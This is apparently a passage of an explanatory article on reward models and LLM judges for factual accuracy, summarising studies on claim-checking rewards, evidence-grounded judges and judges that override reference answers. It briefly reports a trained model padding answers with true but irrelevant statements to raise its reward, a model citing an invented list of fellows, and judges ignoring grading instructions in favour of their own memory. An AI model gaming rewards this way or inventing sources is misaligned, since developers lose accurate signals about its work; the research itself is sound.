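The last term is 1 if the judge prefers the new response and 0 otherwise, while $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the weights. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B trained with several versions of this reward, averaged over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response to the original model's.

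| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

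The reward for precision and detail gave the best precision but the worst win rate. Chen and colleagues read the responses and found that the model had padded them with true but less relevant statements. Replacing the detail term with the quality term raised the win rate from 36.9% to 54.4% but lowered precision from 74.5% to 68.1%. With all three terms, the win rate was above 50% when detail had a low weight and below 50% when its weight was high.

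In the paper's main result, the hallucination rate fell from 55.0% to 31.9% of claims. The paper presents a three-part reward, but this result comes from the version with the weight on detail set to zero. The model's responses also contained 23% more supported claims, so the rate didn't fall only because the model said less. It had no search tool when answering, so it must have become better at recalling facts or at choosing which ones to state.

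This reward still relies partly on memory, because the judge that compares responses doesn't look anything up. The judge is the original Llama model, which writes its own response to the question and then picks the better of the two candidates. Its verdict can't raise precision directly, but it could reward a false claim that sounds helpful. Chen and colleagues didn't have people check the results, and they used the same kind of checker for training and testing, though with different underlying models. They also didn't train a version in which a judge assessed the claims from memory, so the study doesn't measure how much of the gain depended on search.

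Developers can also apply a lookup to the reasoning instead of the answer. A checker would split the reasoning into statements, compare each with a knowledge base, and give a bonus for the supported ones. This could discourage invented memories, such as the 2005 list of fellows that gpt-oss-20b cited. A reward for the final answer alone doesn't penalize such an invention when the answer is right. But the model could also earn the bonus by stating safe, irrelevant facts that don't help it reach the answer, so the bonus can compete with the goal of answering correctly.

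### Faithfulness first, correctness second

Giving the judge documents creates the risk that it will treat whatever they contain as true. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model designed to judge whether an answer is correct separately from whether it agrees with the documents. This Thinking-supervised Reward Model reads a question, some documents and an answer. For each sentence of the answer, it first decides whether the sentence agrees with the documents. It then reasons about what that implies, using its own knowledge as well, and finally decides whether the sentence is correct.

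Their example is a question about when George Orwell wrote *1984*. The document gives 1949 as the year the novel came out, and the answer gives it as the year Orwell wrote it. Orwell had finished the novel in 1948. The document is accurate, but a judge that only looks for a matching date will accept the answer.

The training data came from the search engine of the Chinese company Tencent. One person marked whether each sentence agreed with the documents, and a second person, who could search the web, marked whether it was true.

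The full procedure detected errors slightly better than simpler versions. Its F1 score on false sentences was 0.338, compared with 0.324 without the written reasoning step and 0.319 without the faithfulness step either. Only about 12% of the test sentences were false, so a judge that marked every sentence as false would score 0.22. In a second test, the judge had to find the worst answer to each question. It succeeded 36.4% of the time with the reasoning step and 34.8% without it, a difference of three or four questions out of 214. Further training with reinforcement learning raised the two scores to 0.345 and 36.9%.

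Ma and colleagues then used the model as a reward, alone and together with a second reward model that judged usefulness. GPT-4.1 counted the answers that were entirely correct:

| Reward | 94 difficult Tencent questions | 100 questions from a public dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 48 | 66 |
| Usefulness only | 53 | 76 |
| Correctness only | 50 | 84 |
| Both | 59 | 86 |

The correctness reward produced most of the improvement on the public questions, but by itself it added almost nothing on the difficult ones, where the usefulness reward did slightly better. The difficult set has fewer than 100 questions, so a gap of three answers could easily be chance. Every version of the judge also had the documents, so these results are about how to use evidence and don't show how much a judge gains from having it.

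### The same claims with and without evidence

Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness (2026) made that comparison in *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, a paper for the FEVER workshop on fact verification. They used 300 claims about entries in DBpedia, a knowledge graph drawn from Wikipedia. It stores facts as triples, such as "Eiffel Tower, location, Paris". Two models judged each claim from memory, then again with all the triples directly connected to the people or things it mentions.

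| Model | Claim only | With evidence and reasoning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.67% | 84.33% | 12.67 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.67% | 84.00% | 9.33 |

Chance is unlikely to explain either gain, but the prompts differed in more than the evidence. The second also included ten worked examples and instructions to reason step by step and cite triples. The first had no examples and only requested a verdict and an explanation. The labels differed too, with "true" and "false" in one prompt and "supported" and "refuted" in the other. The examples alone could have helped, because they show how unusual claims are labeled in this dataset. Separating the causes would take at least two more conditions, one with examples and reasoning but no triples and one with triples alone.

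Another difficulty is that the labels record whether DBpedia supports a claim, and the evidence also comes from DBpedia. A true claim missing from the database could count as refuted, and a judge working from memory couldn't know about the gap. Evidence helped most on claims about whether something has a certain property at all, adding 34 points for GPT-4o-mini and 23 for GPT-4.1-mini. Gaps in the database would matter most for these claims, so part of the improvement may reflect agreement with DBpedia more than better knowledge of the world.

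Evidence led GPT-4.1-mini to correct 49 of its verdicts, but also to get 21 wrong that it had previously got right. It wrongly accepted about 6% of the refuted claims and wrongly rejected about 30% of the supported ones.

For training, this is a much better balance of errors than Qwen3-8B's. With the rewards from the earlier example, a guess with a 20% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.19, so abstaining would again be the better choice. Guessing would become worthwhile at a 37% chance, fairly close to the perfect judge's 30%. The two judges assessed different kinds of claim, so this calculation is only an illustration. Still, a judge that rejects whatever it can't find support for doesn't give the model an incentive to invent things, even though it is wrong quite often.

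### When the judge overrules the reference

Evidence can only help if the judge uses it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether judges do by giving them false reference answers. They drew questions from four datasets and replaced each reference in one of two ways. A random swap used another answer of the same type, so a question about a goalkeeper might get an unrelated person's name. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5.

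Each of 13 judges then graded two candidate answers, one matching the true reference and one matching the false one. The judges were told to grade against whichever reference the prompt contained, which should be easy because it only requires comparing two short texts. The table shows how many points of accuracy five of the judges lost when a random false reference replaced the true one.

| Judge | Natural Questions | SciQ (school science) | PopQA | FreshQA (current facts) |
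|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

Most of the errors were rejections of answers that matched the false reference. On SciQ, GPT-4o accepted only 14.0% of the matching answers and 14.5% of the answers that contradicted the reference, so $J$ was about zero and its verdicts were almost unrelated to whether an answer matched. Plausible swaps lowered GPT-4o's performance less, by between 8 and 22 points.

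Several results suggest that memory is why judges ignored the reference. They did so more often when the replacement was a famous person, and less often on questions about fast-changing facts, which they are less likely to have learned firmly in training. Larger models weren't reliably better.

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. An explicit instruction to rely only on the reference helped most consistently, but still left a loss of 34.1 points on SciQ with random swaps. Worked examples made little difference. With plausible swaps, written reasoning reduced the loss on all four datasets, for instance from 10.9 points to 2.3 on PopQA. With random swaps, it increased the loss on three of the four, including SciQ, where the loss rose from 48.7 points to 66.2. Taking a majority vote over several rounds of reasoning gave similar results.

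To see why, the researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct grade into a wrong one. In all 50, the judge had overridden the reference with its own knowledge. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the false reference answer was the actor Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the answer should be Shere Khan, and that the candidate answer, which matched the reference, was therefore wrong.

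That fails to follow the instructions, but it is also factually correct. Most developers would want a reward model not to reward "Bing Russell". The behaviour becomes harmful when the reference is right and the judge's memory is wrong. A judge that strongly associates the 2010 award with Schmidhuber might reject "Sugeno" even when given the correct reference.

One part of the study comes close to testing this. The researchers took questions that a judge had answered differently from the true reference, then used the judge's own answer as the replacement reference. Grading accuracy was almost the same with either reference. Lee and colleagues conclude that judges grade reliably when the reference agrees with their beliefs. The result is also encouraging because the judge followed the true reference about equally well, even though it contradicted the judge's own answer. But many of those answers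 were probably weak guesses or near-synonyms, such as "secularism" for "separationism", so this doesn't show what happens when a judge has a confident false memory.

### What documents add, and what reasoning can do with them

In terms of the information ceiling, a document adds a new source. If $D$ is the retrieved text, the limit on what a verdict can reveal becomes

$$I(V;\hat V \mid q) \le I(V;\hat p, X, D \mid q)$$

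If $D$ includes the IEEE's awards booklet, a judge that learned nothing about Sugeno in training can still reach the right verdict by finding the entry for the right award and year and comparing names.

Retrieval raises the ceiling on a judge's accuracy only if the search finds the right text, and it can add errors. A search may miss the only page that mentions an obscure fact, so the judge will reject a true claim for lack of support. It may also return a page about someone else with the same name. Sources can be wrong or disagree. For example, websites give different birth dates for Mother Teresa. A web search for Schmidhuber would return many accurate pages about neural networks, and a careless judge could treat them as support for a claim about an award that none of them mentions.

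Reasoning is better suited to these problems than to recalling a fact missing from memory, because the premises are now in the prompt. The judge can distinguish a publication date from the date of writing, or identify a page that describes the same award in a different year. It can also combine two documents, or give a list from the awarding body more weight than one from a fan site. These steps resemble the checks that work well in mathematics, although the judge may still need background knowledge to determine which source is more reliable.

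The measured gains from reasoning vary a lot so far. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B followed false references far more reliably than the ordinary version, but the two models also differ in their training. Telling GPT-4o to reason often made it less reliable, and the reasoning step in Ma and colleagues' model added very little. Reasoning also can't supply missing evidence. On claims that required linking several facts, GPT-4.1-mini was right 73% of the time with or without the triples. Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that the directly connected triples may not have included the intermediate links.

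Search also takes time. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per response. Chen and colleagues reduced this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, using 32 high-end processors just to extract and check claims. As with long reasoning, a developer could save money by using search selectively, perhaps only when the judge's confidence is low. But that would miss errors the judge makes with high confidence, because a judge with high confidence in its answer about Schmidhuber would never look up the list of winners.
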